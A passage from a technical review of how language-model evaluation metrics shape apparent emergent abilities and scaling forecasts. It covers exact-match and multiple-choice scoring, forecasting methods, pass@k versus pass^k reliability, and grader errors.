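| Independent errors | 95% | 90% | 73% |
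| Accumulating errors, q = 2 | 99.99% | 90% | 23% |

The second formula fitted most of the tasks well but failed completely on one. The formula weakens the arithmetic of the 2023 argument more than its conclusion, because if r fell smoothly from one model to the next, exact match at a given length would still stay near zero, then climb and level off.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) proposes a correction in the other direction. It attributes most of the risk of error to a few key tokens, whose number grows more slowly than the length of the text. If five key tokens each have a 10% error rate and the rest almost none, about 59% of answers will be correct, whether they are 100 or 200 tokens long. If every token has a 1% error rate, 37% of 100-token answers will be correct and 13% of 200-token answers.

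No single formula can therefore convert exact match into accuracy per token, so researchers have to score each token to find out whether the model improved steadily.

### When only the whole answer counts

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei accepts that some tasks improve smoothly under softer metrics, but argues that the jumps still matter. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants exactly 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but Wei thinks that giving it partial credit is unhelpful and that any rule for doing so would be arbitrary.

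In a similar example on the Stanford team's side, Quanta Magazine notes that 376 seems a much more accurate answer to 100 + 278 than −9.34. However, token edit distance does not measure how close two numbers are in value. An answer of 2724 instead of 9724 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7000. If the correct answer were 400, then 399 would have three wrong digits and 900 only one. Berti and colleagues therefore doubt that edit distance measures skill at arithmetic.

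A model can also improve its edit distance without learning to add. For example, it can gain a correct digit by learning that any five-digit sum of two four-digit numbers begins with 1. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues more generally that the dispute concerns what a metric means for mastery of a task as well as the metric's mathematical form.

Partial credit does not guarantee a straight curve. Berti and colleagues cite a jump in French-to-English translation as evidence that emergence persists under metrics that give partial credit. The metric was BLEU, which counts the runs of one, two, three and four words that a translation shares with a reference and takes the geometric mean of the four shares. Schaeffer and colleagues show in simulations that BLEU also falls sharply as errors per token increase. A perfect three-word translation can score zero because it contains no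 run of four words, and a single zero share makes the geometric mean zero. Apart from such cases, a model that gets each word right independently with probability p would score about p^2.5. This bends the curve much less than exact match over ten words does, so it may explain only part of a jump.

Zhao and colleagues score a model by its highest loss on any single token of the correct answer, with the preceding correct tokens supplied. This avoids both a cutoff and an arbitrary rule for near misses. Like exact match, the score is good only if the model does well on every token, but it changes continuously. For the eight-digit product, it would fall from 1.20 to 0.05 as the middle digits improved from 30% to 95%.

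The two sides disagree less about arithmetic than their examples suggest. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the best metric depends on what people want, and *Is It Possible to Truly Understand Performance in LLMs?*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that all-or-nothing scoring may work well for a sum like 1 + 1. Wei's argument is a good reason to report exact match to someone who needs correct sums, but it gives no reason to think that the model changed abruptly.

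### Tasks that need every step

The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), compares an emergent ability to jumping over a one-metre hurdle. As an athlete trains, their jumps get higher gradually, but their chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply once their average jump is close to a metre. If the jumps have a standard deviation of 5 cm, the athlete will succeed 2% of the time with an average jump of 90 cm, 50% with 100 cm and 98% with 110 cm.

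Barak accepts that many abrupt curves disappear when the metric changes, but does not conclude that all emergent abilities are mirages. In many real tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, a single wrong step can ruin the result, so an all-or-nothing metric reflects what the task requires. For example, a program that fails to run because of one bad line is of little use, even if the other lines are good.

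Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same formula to argue that scores on short tasks can make progress look too slow. If a model completes each step correctly with probability p and never corrects a mistake, the number of steps it can complete with a 50% chance of success is about

H = ln 0.5 / ln p

At p = 0.99 this is 69 steps, and at p = 0.999 it is 693. A gain of 0.9 percentage points, which would barely show on a chart of accuracy per step, makes the achievable task ten times longer.

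To test how well models carry out long tasks, Sinha and colleagues gave them a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per step, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that far.

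Accuracy per step fell partly because the models' input included their own earlier mistakes. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, the models, even the larger ones, made more mistakes in later turns. Thinking models, which write out their reasoning before answering, did not have this problem. Of those tested in 2025, GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one turn, and Claude 4 Sonnet could carry out 432.

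These results weaken any prediction of performance on long tasks from performance on short ones. They also show that a smooth metric is not always more informative, since models with near-perfect scores on the first step differed widely in their all-or-nothing scores on the long task.

### Explaining a jump and forecasting one

Emergence in the 2022 sense also meant that an ability was unpredictable. In their original paper, Wei and colleagues acknowledged that exact match could make small, compounding improvements look like emergence, but added that the steady fall in loss did not enable them to predict the scale at which scores would rise. Wei replied to the 2023 paper that he had seen no substantial evidence that smooth metrics could predict exact match or multiple-choice accuracy. The computer scientist Tianshi Li told Quanta Magazine that the abilities were still unpredictable, because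 the 2023 paper did not explain how to tell which metrics would show an abrupt improvement, or when.

It is easy to find a smooth version of a curve afterwards, because some monotone transformation will straighten any rising curve. Schaeffer and colleagues used existing metrics rather than inventing a transformation to fit their data, although this is still not the same as making a forecast. The Brier score dates from 1950, and token edit distance adapts a standard way to compare strings.

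To make a real forecast, researchers would measure the loss on the answers using only small models, extrapolate it to a larger model, convert it into exact match and compare the result with the larger model's score. The conversion magnifies small errors. If the extrapolation gives p = 0.98 and the true value is 0.99, the forecast for a 30-token answer will be 55% instead of 74%. Differences between tokens and between items add more error. Berti and colleagues list several forecasting methods developed since, including one that samples small models many times to measure very low success rates.

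The deeper obstacle, according to Barak, is that using the formula requires knowing which simpler parts make up a task, and for many real tasks nobody knows this before a model has solved them. Even a perfect forecast of the next model's loss might not reveal which new tasks it will be able to do.

### What follows from a jump in exact match

Schaeffer and colleagues weakened their claims between the preprint and the published paper. In the preprint, they wrote that the choice of metric was "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. In *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a news article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Schaeffer said that the mirage existed only because of that choice, and that people should be able to see artificial general intelligence coming. The published paper says that metrics are possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities,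 and that language models may still have emergent abilities.

The evidence supports the published version of the argument. The formula and the image experiments show that exact match can turn steady progress into a jump, and the arithmetic results fit that explanation. But the argument needs the loss on the task to fall smoothly, and Wei cites a BIG-bench task, transcribing words into phonetic symbols, where the loss has a large kink. He also points to tasks on which scores fall over several model sizes before they rise sharply. Exact match could not fall if every token on every item became more likely to be correct as models grew.

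*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported cases of emergence. Some jumps remain under continuous metrics such as the Brier score, as *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* found for MMLU.

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) uses a stricter sense of emergence that requires internal reorganisation. This reorganisation need not be abrupt, so a smooth curve does not rule out emergence in this sense either.

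A jump in exact match is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the model's ability jumped. Researchers also need to show that the loss on the answers changed abruptly, with enough items to detect rare successes in small models and enough model sizes to locate the change. Claims of steady improvement must meet the same standard. A smooth edit-distance curve through four model sizes is not enough, because an average over all digits can hide a sudden improvement in the two digits that matter most.

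## How multiple-choice scoring distorts steady change

Compounding errors can explain a jump in exact match on long answers, but they can't explain why multiple-choice accuracy is hard to predict from small models when the answer is a single letter. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced much of this difficulty to the probabilities that models assign to the wrong options. Even if the probability of the correct option rises steadily, whether the model gets the item right also depends on how much probability each wrong option receives.

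### From a probability to a score

Evaluators often test a base model, one that has only been pretrained, without having it write anything. They look up the probability the model gives to each option as the next piece of text, and treat the most probable option as the model's answer.

The calculation starts with the log-probability of the correct option, measured against everything else the model could have produced, and converts it into an ordinary probability, p(correct). The code then discards all text that is not on the list of options and calculates

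share of the correct option = p(correct) / sum of p over the listed options

Accuracy depends only on whether the correct option has the largest share, while the Brier score uses the size of every share.

A monotone transformation converts log-probability to probability, but none converts probability to share, because the share also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Two models with the same p(correct) can therefore have different shares, and no change of scale can remove this difference.

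Suppose three models of increasing size answer a question to which A is the correct answer.

| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A (correct) | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| Probability of B | 0.012 | 0.050 | 0.030 |
| Probability of C | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Probability of D | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Share of A | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.755 | 0.961 | 0.399 |
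| Accuracy | 0 | 0 | 1 |

From the small model to the medium one, the probability of the correct answer, A, doubles, but the medium model still gets the item wrong because the probability of B more than quadruples. A's share of the total probability on the answer choices does not change, and the Brier score gets worse. From the medium model to the next size up, the probability of A doubles again, and accuracy goes from 0 to 1. The log-probability of A rises by 0.69 both times.

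A wrong option can gain probability for the same reason as the right one. Once a model learns that a question about Australia's capital calls for an Australian city, it will give more probability to both Canberra and Sydney. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect options tend to rise together as compute increases. But for any given probability of the correct option, the probability of the incorrect ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

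### How far the correlation falls

The study tested five families of open models (Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360), with up to 13 billion parameters, on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. Some families consisted of models of different sizes, and others of snapshots of one model at different points in training. For each benchmark item, the researchers calculated the correlation between training compute and score across the models in a family. A rank correlation of 1 means that the score rose with every increase in compute.

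The results for ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, were typical.

| Score for each item | Items with a rank correlation above 0.75 |
|---|---|
| Log-probability of the correct option | about 90% |
| Probability of the correct option | about 90% |
| Share among the listed options | about 40% |
| Brier score | about 40% |
| Accuracy | fewer |

The researchers repeated the comparison for other benchmarks and model families, summarising the correlations in several ways. The metrics ranked in this order at least 82% of the time with one type of correlation and 90% with another.

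Part of the final drop comes from the arithmetic of rank correlation. If only the largest of eight models gets an item right, the rank correlation between accuracy and compute is 0.58, even though accuracy rose once and never fell. The fall from 90% to 40% is better evidence because probabilities and shares are both continuous. It also shows the limits of switching to the Brier score, as the 2023 mirage paper did for LaMDA, because that score still depends on the wrong options.

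### Why the fluctuations do not average out

Multiple-choice accuracy depends on which wrong option gets the probability, and averages do not show this. Averaging over a large benchmark would mostly cancel the effect of wrong options if they only added random error to each item's score.

A model that gives the correct option 40% probability on a four-option item can be scored right or wrong, depending on how it divides the other 60%. If each wrong option gets 20%, the model is right. If one wrong option gets 50% and the other two get 5% each, it is wrong. On a 1,000-item test, a model that divides the 60% evenly on 800 items and unevenly on 200 scores 80%, while a model that does each on 500 scores 50%, even though both give the correct option 40% on every item. To forecast accuracy exactly, researchers would therefore have to forecast the probability of every wrong option on every item.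 Schaeffer and colleagues suggest this might be possible but did not try to forecast any model's score.

In practice, the pattern of wrong answers may change steadily enough for averaged measures to predict accuracy. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, compared average accuracy with several averaged measures, including the log-probability of the correct answer. For most of these measures, an S-shaped curve accounted for more than 95% of the variance in accuracy. But the models shared one training recipe, and a different mix of training data could change which wrong options they give high probability.

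### The correction for guessing

To allow for the chance floor, evaluators usually apply this correction:

corrected score = (a − g)/(1 − g)

where a is accuracy and g is the floor. The correction assumes that the model knows a share k of the answers and guesses blindly on the rest, so that a = k + (1 − k)g, and solves for k. An accuracy of 40% with four options becomes 20%. The correction makes benchmarks with different floors easier to compare, since an accuracy of 60% becomes 47% with four options but only 20% with two. Krajewski and colleagues estimate g from the average score of ten tiny models instead of the number of options, which allows for benchmarks where an ignorant model does better or worse than blind guessing.

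The formula only shifts and stretches the scale, so every bend, flat stretch and crossing in the curve remains. The corrected score does not reflect the progress of the medium-sized model in the example above, because its answer is still wrong. The formula's assumption about guessing is also crude. A model that can always rule out two of the four options and guesses between the others will score 50%. The correction turns this into 33%, the same as for a model that knows a third of the answers and nothing about the rest. A model that often picks attractive wrong options and scores 15% gets a corrected score of −13%.

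Correcting scores for guessing also does not reduce noise. On 200 four-option items, a guesser's accuracy has a standard error of 3 percentage points, and the correction raises it to 4. When fitting their curves, Krajewski and colleagues leave out runs that score less than 5 points above chance because such scores are too noisy.

### Letters or full text

The question format can shift the whole curve. In the letter format, the prompt lists the options as A, B, C and D, and the code compares the probabilities of the letters. In the full-text format, also called cloze, the prompt contains only the question, and the code scores the text of each option separately. Because the options never appear together in the full-text format, the model cannot properly handle "none of the above".

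*Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) points out that full-text scoring also mixes up how likely an option is as an answer with how likely it is as a piece of English. Long options are at a disadvantage because each extra token lowers the probability. Evaluators can divide the log-probability by the number of tokens or characters, but this may change which option scores highest. If a three-token option has a log-probability of −6 and a two-token option has −5, the two-token option has the higher total but the lower score per token (−2.5 against −2). Another method divides the option's probability by its probability without the question, so that an unusual phrase like "Whirlpool bath" can compete with "Bathtub".

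Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) tracked a 7-billion-parameter model's MMLU scores during training in *OLMES*, a proposed standard for evaluations. In the letter format, the model scored at chance until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens, then improved. In the full-text format, the same snapshots of the model scored above chance much earlier and improved gradually, but later levelled off. The letter format required the model to connect letters with options, a separate skill from knowing MMLU's 57 subjects. Scoring the letter format with the Brier score instead of accuracy would not reveal the earlier knowledge, because the probabilities of the letters would not reflect it.

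Strong models, unlike weak ones, score higher with letters than with full text. Llama3-70B scored 93.7% on ARC Challenge with letters and 69.0% with full text. Gu and colleagues recommend testing every model in both formats and reporting the better score. This is fair to both weak and strong models, but a capability curve can then switch formats partway along.

Neither format is better for every benchmark. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared them on 22 models without worked examples in the prompt.

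| Benchmark | Letters | Full text |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 77.8% | 41.5% |
| MMLU | 63.6% | 40.1% |
| HellaSwag | 34.4% | 70.8% |
| PIQA | 60.3% | 78.0% |

The task in HellaSwag is to pick the most plausible continuation of a short scene, which is close to what models do in pretraining. Questions of the form "Which of the following...?" make little sense without the options. Adding worked examples narrowed the gaps, but even ten often did not close them.

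### Forecasts from small models

Anyone forecasting benchmark scores faces all of these effects at once. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 (39%) as pretraining loss fell. On the rest, scores were noisy, showed no trend, declined, changed direction or jumped suddenly. On CommonsenseQA, scores changed direction in one study but followed a clean trend in another that offered more answer choices. The two studies also used different model designs, so the number of choices may not be the cause.

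Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, trained 1,050 models on 25 collections of text to test a more modest forecast, whether results from small models could be used to predict which of two collections would give a 1-billion-parameter model higher accuracy. On half of the ten main benchmarks, the raw probability of the correct answer was a better guide at small sizes than either accuracy or the correct answer's share of the probability across the options. On two programming benchmarks, using raw probability raised the rate of correct predictions from about chance to 80%. As the small models approached the target's compute, however, accuracy and share tended to become better guides. This fits the account of Schaeffer and colleagues, since raw probability avoids the noise from wrong options, but the accuracy being predicted still depends on them.

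Krajewski and colleagues make the strongest case that accuracy itself is predictable. They fit a curve directly from compute to accuracy,

−ln Q = A/C^α

where Q is accuracy, corrected for guessing on multiple-choice tests, C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. On models with up to 6.7 times the compute of those used for the fit, the average error was 1.5 percentage points. Predicting the loss on the answers first and then converting it to accuracy gave errors of 4.4 to 4.7 points, because mistakes in the first step carried over into the second. But the method needs small models that already score above chance, so it cannot say when a flat curve will start to rise.

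A fixed formula may also be too rigid. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to predict later accuracy from earlier accuracy and the losses on individual tokens. The network's average error over 66 tasks was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for a logistic curve.

### Models that reason before they answer

Many current models reason at length before they choose an option, so the probability of "C" straight after the question may reveal little about the final answer. Companies also often do not disclose probabilities. The first problem is older than reasoning models. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities badly misrepresented the written answers of models trained to follow instructions. *Global PIQA* (2025), a commonsense benchmark in more than 100 languages, uses full-text probabilities only for base models and has the others write an answer. The correlations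 that Schaeffer and colleagues report come entirely from probability-based scoring, so they do not show how predictable written answers are.

Probabilities can still be informative if researchers measure them on a worked solution instead of the bare answer. In *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025) measured a small model's loss on reasoning written by a much stronger one, giving more weight to the tokens the stronger model was most confident about. At 1 billion parameters, the small model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell during training, but its loss on suitable text improved smoothly.

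*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to 18 reasoning models from six families. It combined 80 statistics about each model's predictions on expert solutions, such as how often the expert's next token was among the model's top five guesses. On unseen benchmarks, the resulting ranking of models had a correlation of 0.81 with their true accuracy, compared with 0.36 for a ranking by loss on web text. Koh and colleagues' measure reached only 0.33, so a solution's probability is a weak predictor by itself when models come from different families. All these methods need access to the tested model's probabilities.

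van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, avoid that requirement by making the items easier. They put part of a correct solution in the prompt, either its opening or the whole text with some words masked, and let the model write its answer. Small models that score near zero without help then start to succeed, and accuracy rises smoothly with the size of the hint. In its simplest form, their formula is

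accuracy = σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)

where C is the logarithm of compute or model size, H is the hint level, σ is the logistic function and the βs are fitted constants. Setting H to 0 gives a forecast for a larger model without hints. On three benchmarks of mathematics and expert questions, the method cut the median error from 21 percentage points to 4.3. It needs a reference solution for each item, and it assumes that a given increase in the hint is worth the same increase in scale for every model, which was closer to the truth for some model families than for others.

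## Pass rates over repeated attempts

Hints help a model that scores near zero by making the items easier. Evaluators can also detect a weak ability by letting the model try each unchanged item many times. Language models usually pick tokens partly at random, so a model can fail an item on one attempt and solve it on the next. Evaluators must then decide what counts as a pass over several attempts.

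### One success or all successes

Suppose a model solves an item with probability p on every attempt, and the attempts are independent. Evaluators use three metrics:

- pass@1 = p, the probability of success on a single attempt
- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds
- pass^k = p^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed

| pass@1 | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
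|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@100 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| pass@8 | 8% | 57% | 99.6% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| pass^8 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.4% | 43% | 92% |

A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts looks incapable by pass@1 but fairly capable by pass@100. A model that succeeds on 90% of attempts looks strong by pass@1 but fails pass^8 more often than not.

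The choice of metric changes when an ability seems to emerge. If the odds of success, p/(1 − p), are proportional to training compute, pass@100 reaches 50% with 1/144 of the compute that pass@1 needs, while pass^8 needs 11 times as much as pass@1. Choosing between the 50% and 80% time horizons, which measure how long a task a model can complete at each success rate, is similar.

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) matches each metric to a practical question. Pass@1 describes a typical single attempt, pass@k shows whether retrying can turn a failure into a success, and pass^k shows whether success is reproducible. Programmers adopted pass@k because unit tests, short programs that check other code, can identify a working solution among several attempts. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^k for work such as customer service, where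 an agent has to handle the same request correctly every time.

Evaluators do not know p, so they estimate these metrics from a sample of attempts at each item. The standard estimate of pass^k is the share of all sets of k attempts that contain only successes. For pass@k, it is the share that contain at least one success. If a model solves an item on 5 of 10 attempts, there are 120 ways to choose three of them. Ten of these sets contain only successes and ten contain only failures, so the estimates are 8.3% for pass^3 and 91.7% for pass@3. Using the observed success rate of 0.5 as p in the formulas would instead give 12.5% and 87.5%. On average, this method overstates pass^k and understates pass@k. The standard estimates need at least k attempts per item.

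*Understanding AI Benchmarks* warns that developers may report scores at different values of k for the same benchmark, so those scores cannot be compared directly.

### Averages over different items

Pass@k and pass^k transform each item's success rate before averaging, so they can change which of two models scores higher on a benchmark. Suppose one model always solves half the items and never solves the rest, while another solves every item 40% of the time. The first leads on pass@1 (50% against 40%) and on pass^20 (50% against almost zero), but the second leads on pass@20 (almost 100% against 50%).

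A benchmark's average pass@1 does not determine its pass^k. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave models 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks, such as refunding an order or updating an insurance claim. Software checked whether each attempt made the right changes to the company's records and no others.

| | pass@1 | pass@1 to the power of 20 | Actual pass^20 |
|---|---|---|---|
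| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 0.03% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 0.0015% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 0.0002% | 10.9% |

Claude Opus 5 solved nearly half the tasks on all 20 attempts. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once but only 10.9% every time, so its results on most tasks varied between attempts. It trailed Claude Opus 5 by 15 points on pass@1 and by 37 points on pass^20.

Comparing pass@k with pass^k can show whether failure depends on the task or on the attempt. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on multi-stage analytical tasks, found that the two metrics were equal for GPT-6 Astra on one group of tasks with three attempts each, so the agent solved each of those tasks on all three attempts or on none.

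### Why the average follows a power law

Plotting pass@k against k produces another kind of scaling curve, with attempts on the horizontal axis instead of model size. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew such curves for up to 10,000 attempts per problem. Pythia-160M, a model with 160 million parameters, solved 0.27% of a set of mathematics problems with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. For many models and tasks, −ln(pass@k) fell roughly as a power law,

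−ln(pass@k) ≈ a × k^(−b)

where a and b are positive constants. When most items have been solved, the left-hand side is almost the same as the failure rate, 1 − pass@k.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that a power law across a benchmark is puzzling. If a model solves an item with probability p on each attempt, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially and therefore much faster than any power law. They attribute the power law to benchmarks mixing items of very different difficulty.

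| Failure rate after | 1 attempt | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item with p = 10% | 90% | 35% | 0.003% | 0% | 0% |
| Item with p = 1% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 0% |
| Item with p = 0.1% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| Average | 96% | 75% | 42% | 12% | 0.002% |

Each item's failure rate falls sharply over a fairly narrow range of k. The average falls more slowly because harder items still fail after easier ones are solved. After 1,000 attempts no harder items remain, and the average falls sharply too. A power law could continue indefinitely only if there were always harder items.

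To derive the power law, let f(p) be the density of items with success rate p. The average failure rate is

∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp

with p running from 0 to 1. If success rates are spread evenly over that range, so that f(p) = 1, the integral equals 1/(k + 1). That is already a power law for large k, with b = 1.

More generally, suppose that f(p) is close to C × p^(b−1) near zero, where C is a constant. After many attempts, only items with very small p still contribute failures, and for these (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp). The integral then becomes

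∫ C × p^(b−1) × e^(−kp) dp ≈ C × Γ(b) × k^(−b)

where Γ(b), the gamma function, is a fixed number for a given b. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse under mild conditions, that a power law in the average requires this pile-up of items near zero. The more items there are near zero, the smaller b is. With b = 1, ten times as many attempts cut failures to a tenth, but with b = 0.3 they only halve them.

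To test the explanation, Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed the Pythia models' results on 128 mathematics problems. As k increased, −ln(pass@k) fell exponentially on each problem, but the negative log of pass@k averaged across the problems followed a power law. The distribution of single-attempt success rates had the predicted tail near zero.

The slope of such a curve therefore depends on the benchmark as well as on the model. Removing the hardest items would make the curve steeper without any change to the model. Training can also change the slope, as *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) shows in a simplified mathematical model. A straight line on a logarithmic chart is not enough to identify the mechanism behind it. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2024) derives a power law from a different starting point, a model of memorisation.

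Extending the line is also risky. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, explain that a fit to small numbers of attempts (k) can reflect a term that fades as k grows. Suppose the failure rate is 0.9/k + 0.1/k^0.1. It falls from 100% with one attempt to 17% with ten, and a straight line through these points on logarithmic axes predicts 0.08% after 10,000 attempts. The actual rate is 4%, because the second term shrinks much more slowly than the first.

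### Measuring success rates near zero

Forecasts of this kind depend on the hardest items, which are also the most difficult to measure. If a model fails all 100 attempts at an item, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level, so 100 attempts are too few to distinguish a rate of 1 in 10,000 from zero. An evaluator needs about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing even one success at that rate.

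*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem with a method called PassUntil. The method samples answers to each item until one or two pass, up to a limit of about 100,000 attempts. If r answers pass in K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. This estimate is too high on average when r is small. For an item with a true success rate of 0.1%, stopping at the first success gives an average estimate of about 0.7%, because lucky early successes produce very high estimates. Stopping at the second success gives an average of about 0.2%.

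The team trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. They assumed, as the 2023 mirage paper did, that the loss on each token of the answer falls as a power law, which gives a success rate of

e^(−c × N^(−α))

for a model with N parameters, where c and α are positive constants. After fitting this curve to models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, they predicted the success rate of the largest model. They fitted it both to the average over all items and to each item separately. For items with too few successes, they also used the loss on the correct answer.

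| Task | Actual | Predicted from separate items | Predicted from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code, first series | 5.990% | 5.987% | 6.550% |
| Writing code, second series | 4.279% | 4.402% | 5.191% |
| Reasoning about dates | 0.346% | 0.352% | 0.377% |
| Naming films from emoji | 0.261% | 0.311% | 0.238% |

The first prediction, which the paper highlights, was off by only 0.05% of the true value. The same method was off by 19% on the film task, where the simpler fit did better. The test was also modest, since the largest model was only 1.6 times the size of the next largest. Still, it showed that small models were improving steadily on tasks where they would all have scored zero on an ordinary test.

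Some tasks did not follow the formula. If the formula holds, ln(−ln(success rate)) falls in a straight line as ln N rises. Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks in which a model had to pick up an unusual pattern from a few examples. On five, the curve bent downwards, so larger models improved faster than the formula predicts, which they called accelerated emergence. The other three tasks lacked data because the smallest models never succeeded, even with 100,000 attempts.

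Compounding errors do not explain the acceleration. Hu and colleagues proved that if a task has several steps and each follows the formula at its own rate, the line for the whole task bends the other way, because the slowest-improving step eventually limits performance. They suggested that a model contains several circuits, or internal mechanisms, that can solve the task, and that a faster-improving one takes over as the model grows. A curve based on two circuits fitted the data better, but it had twice as many adjustable constants, and the team conceded that they had not checked the mechanism. The evidence for the bend is also limited, because each task had only 20 questions. Even if it is real, accelerated emergence is a smooth deviation from one forecasting formula, not a jump.

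PassUntil is now mainly of historical interest. Its largest model had about a thousandth as many parameters as Kimi-K3, and stopping at the first or second success gives only a rough estimate of the success rate on any one item. Later methods pool information across items. Schaeffer and colleagues count the items that a model never solved and fit a distribution of success rates that puts the same share of items below the measurable limit. On synthetic data, the error in estimating b was about a tenth of that from fitting a straight line.

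Kazdan and colleagues found that this fit was itself skewed and replaced it with one that uses the exact number of successes and attempts on each item. They also direct new attempts to the items that seem hardest. With an average of 1 to 100 attempts per item, their forecasts of pass@k were at least as accurate as those of earlier methods when checked against 10,000 attempts per item. The method still assumes a shape for the distribution near zero, where it has the least data. It also assumes that attempts are independent, so it doesn't apply to agents that learn from their failures. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) predicts each item's success rate from the model's ability and the item's difficulty.

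More attempts cannot make up for having few items. Milletarì and Kundu separate the uncertainty due to chance on each attempt from the uncertainty due to which items are in the benchmark. Suppose a benchmark has 100 items whose success rates average 50%, with a standard deviation of 40 points. With one attempt per item, the standard error in estimating the average success rate on all tasks of that kind is 5 points. Unlimited attempts would reduce it only to 4 points.

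### Guessing and weak graders

A success after thousands of attempts may be a lucky guess. On a question with four options, a model that guesses at random has a pass@1 of 25% but a pass@8 of 90%. PassUntil therefore works only for tasks where random guessing scores zero. For the same reason, Hu and colleagues removed films whose titles are common words, such as "It".

Guessing can also solve mathematics problems if many of them share the same few answers. *Keep Guessing?* (Yona, Honovich and colleagues, 2024) compared repeated sampling with guessing answers in order of how common they were in the training set. On mathematical and factual questions, this guessing solved more problems than some language models did.

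Brown and colleagues offer some evidence against guessing. They read 105 chains of reasoning from Llama-3-8B-Instruct that reached correct answers on school mathematics problems, and judged over 90% of them valid. For problems the model solved at most 10% of the time, 11 of 15 chains were valid, one was not, and three belonged to a problem with a wrong answer key. But they checked a much stronger model than Pythia-160M, on problems it solved far more often than 1 time in 10,000, so Pythia's 57% could still include many lucky guesses. If so, the derivation of the power law would still hold, but the curve would partly describe how common the answers are.

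Guessing is less likely to explain success on computer programs and formal proofs. All the Pythia models scored zero on a set of competitive programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts each. The greater risk with these tasks is a grader that accepts wrong answers. Suppose that 1% of a model's programs are correct and another 1% are wrong but pass the tests. After 100 attempts, the apparent pass@100 is 87%, while the true figure is 63%. A user who accepts the first program that passes will get a correct one only 43% of the time, and more attempts cannot raise that above 50%.

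In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this effect by running a much larger set of tests on programs that had passed a benchmark's original tests. Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those that had passed. Even with unlimited attempts, some models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o. When the team subtracted a penalty for each faulty program, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and sometimes zero.

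*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that stronger models' wrong outputs pass fixed checks more often. A stronger model's passing programs can still be wrong less often. If a weak model gets 10 of 100 programs right and 5% of its wrong ones pass, about a third of its passing programs are wrong. If a strong model gets 80 right and 20% of its wrong ones pass, the share is about 5%. Adding more language models as judges may not help, because judges that miss the same errors can make a wrong answer more likely to pass.

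Graders can also reject correct answers. Brown and colleagues found that 35 of 122 programming problems had tests that rejected at least one solution the benchmark listed as correct. In a collection of real software bugs, 11.3% of the problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same solution, although leaving these problems out hardly changed the curve. An occasional false rejection matters little for pass@k, because another attempt can succeed, but it can greatly lower pass^k. If a grader wrongly rejects 2% of correct attempts, a perfect agent will have a pass^20 of only 67%.

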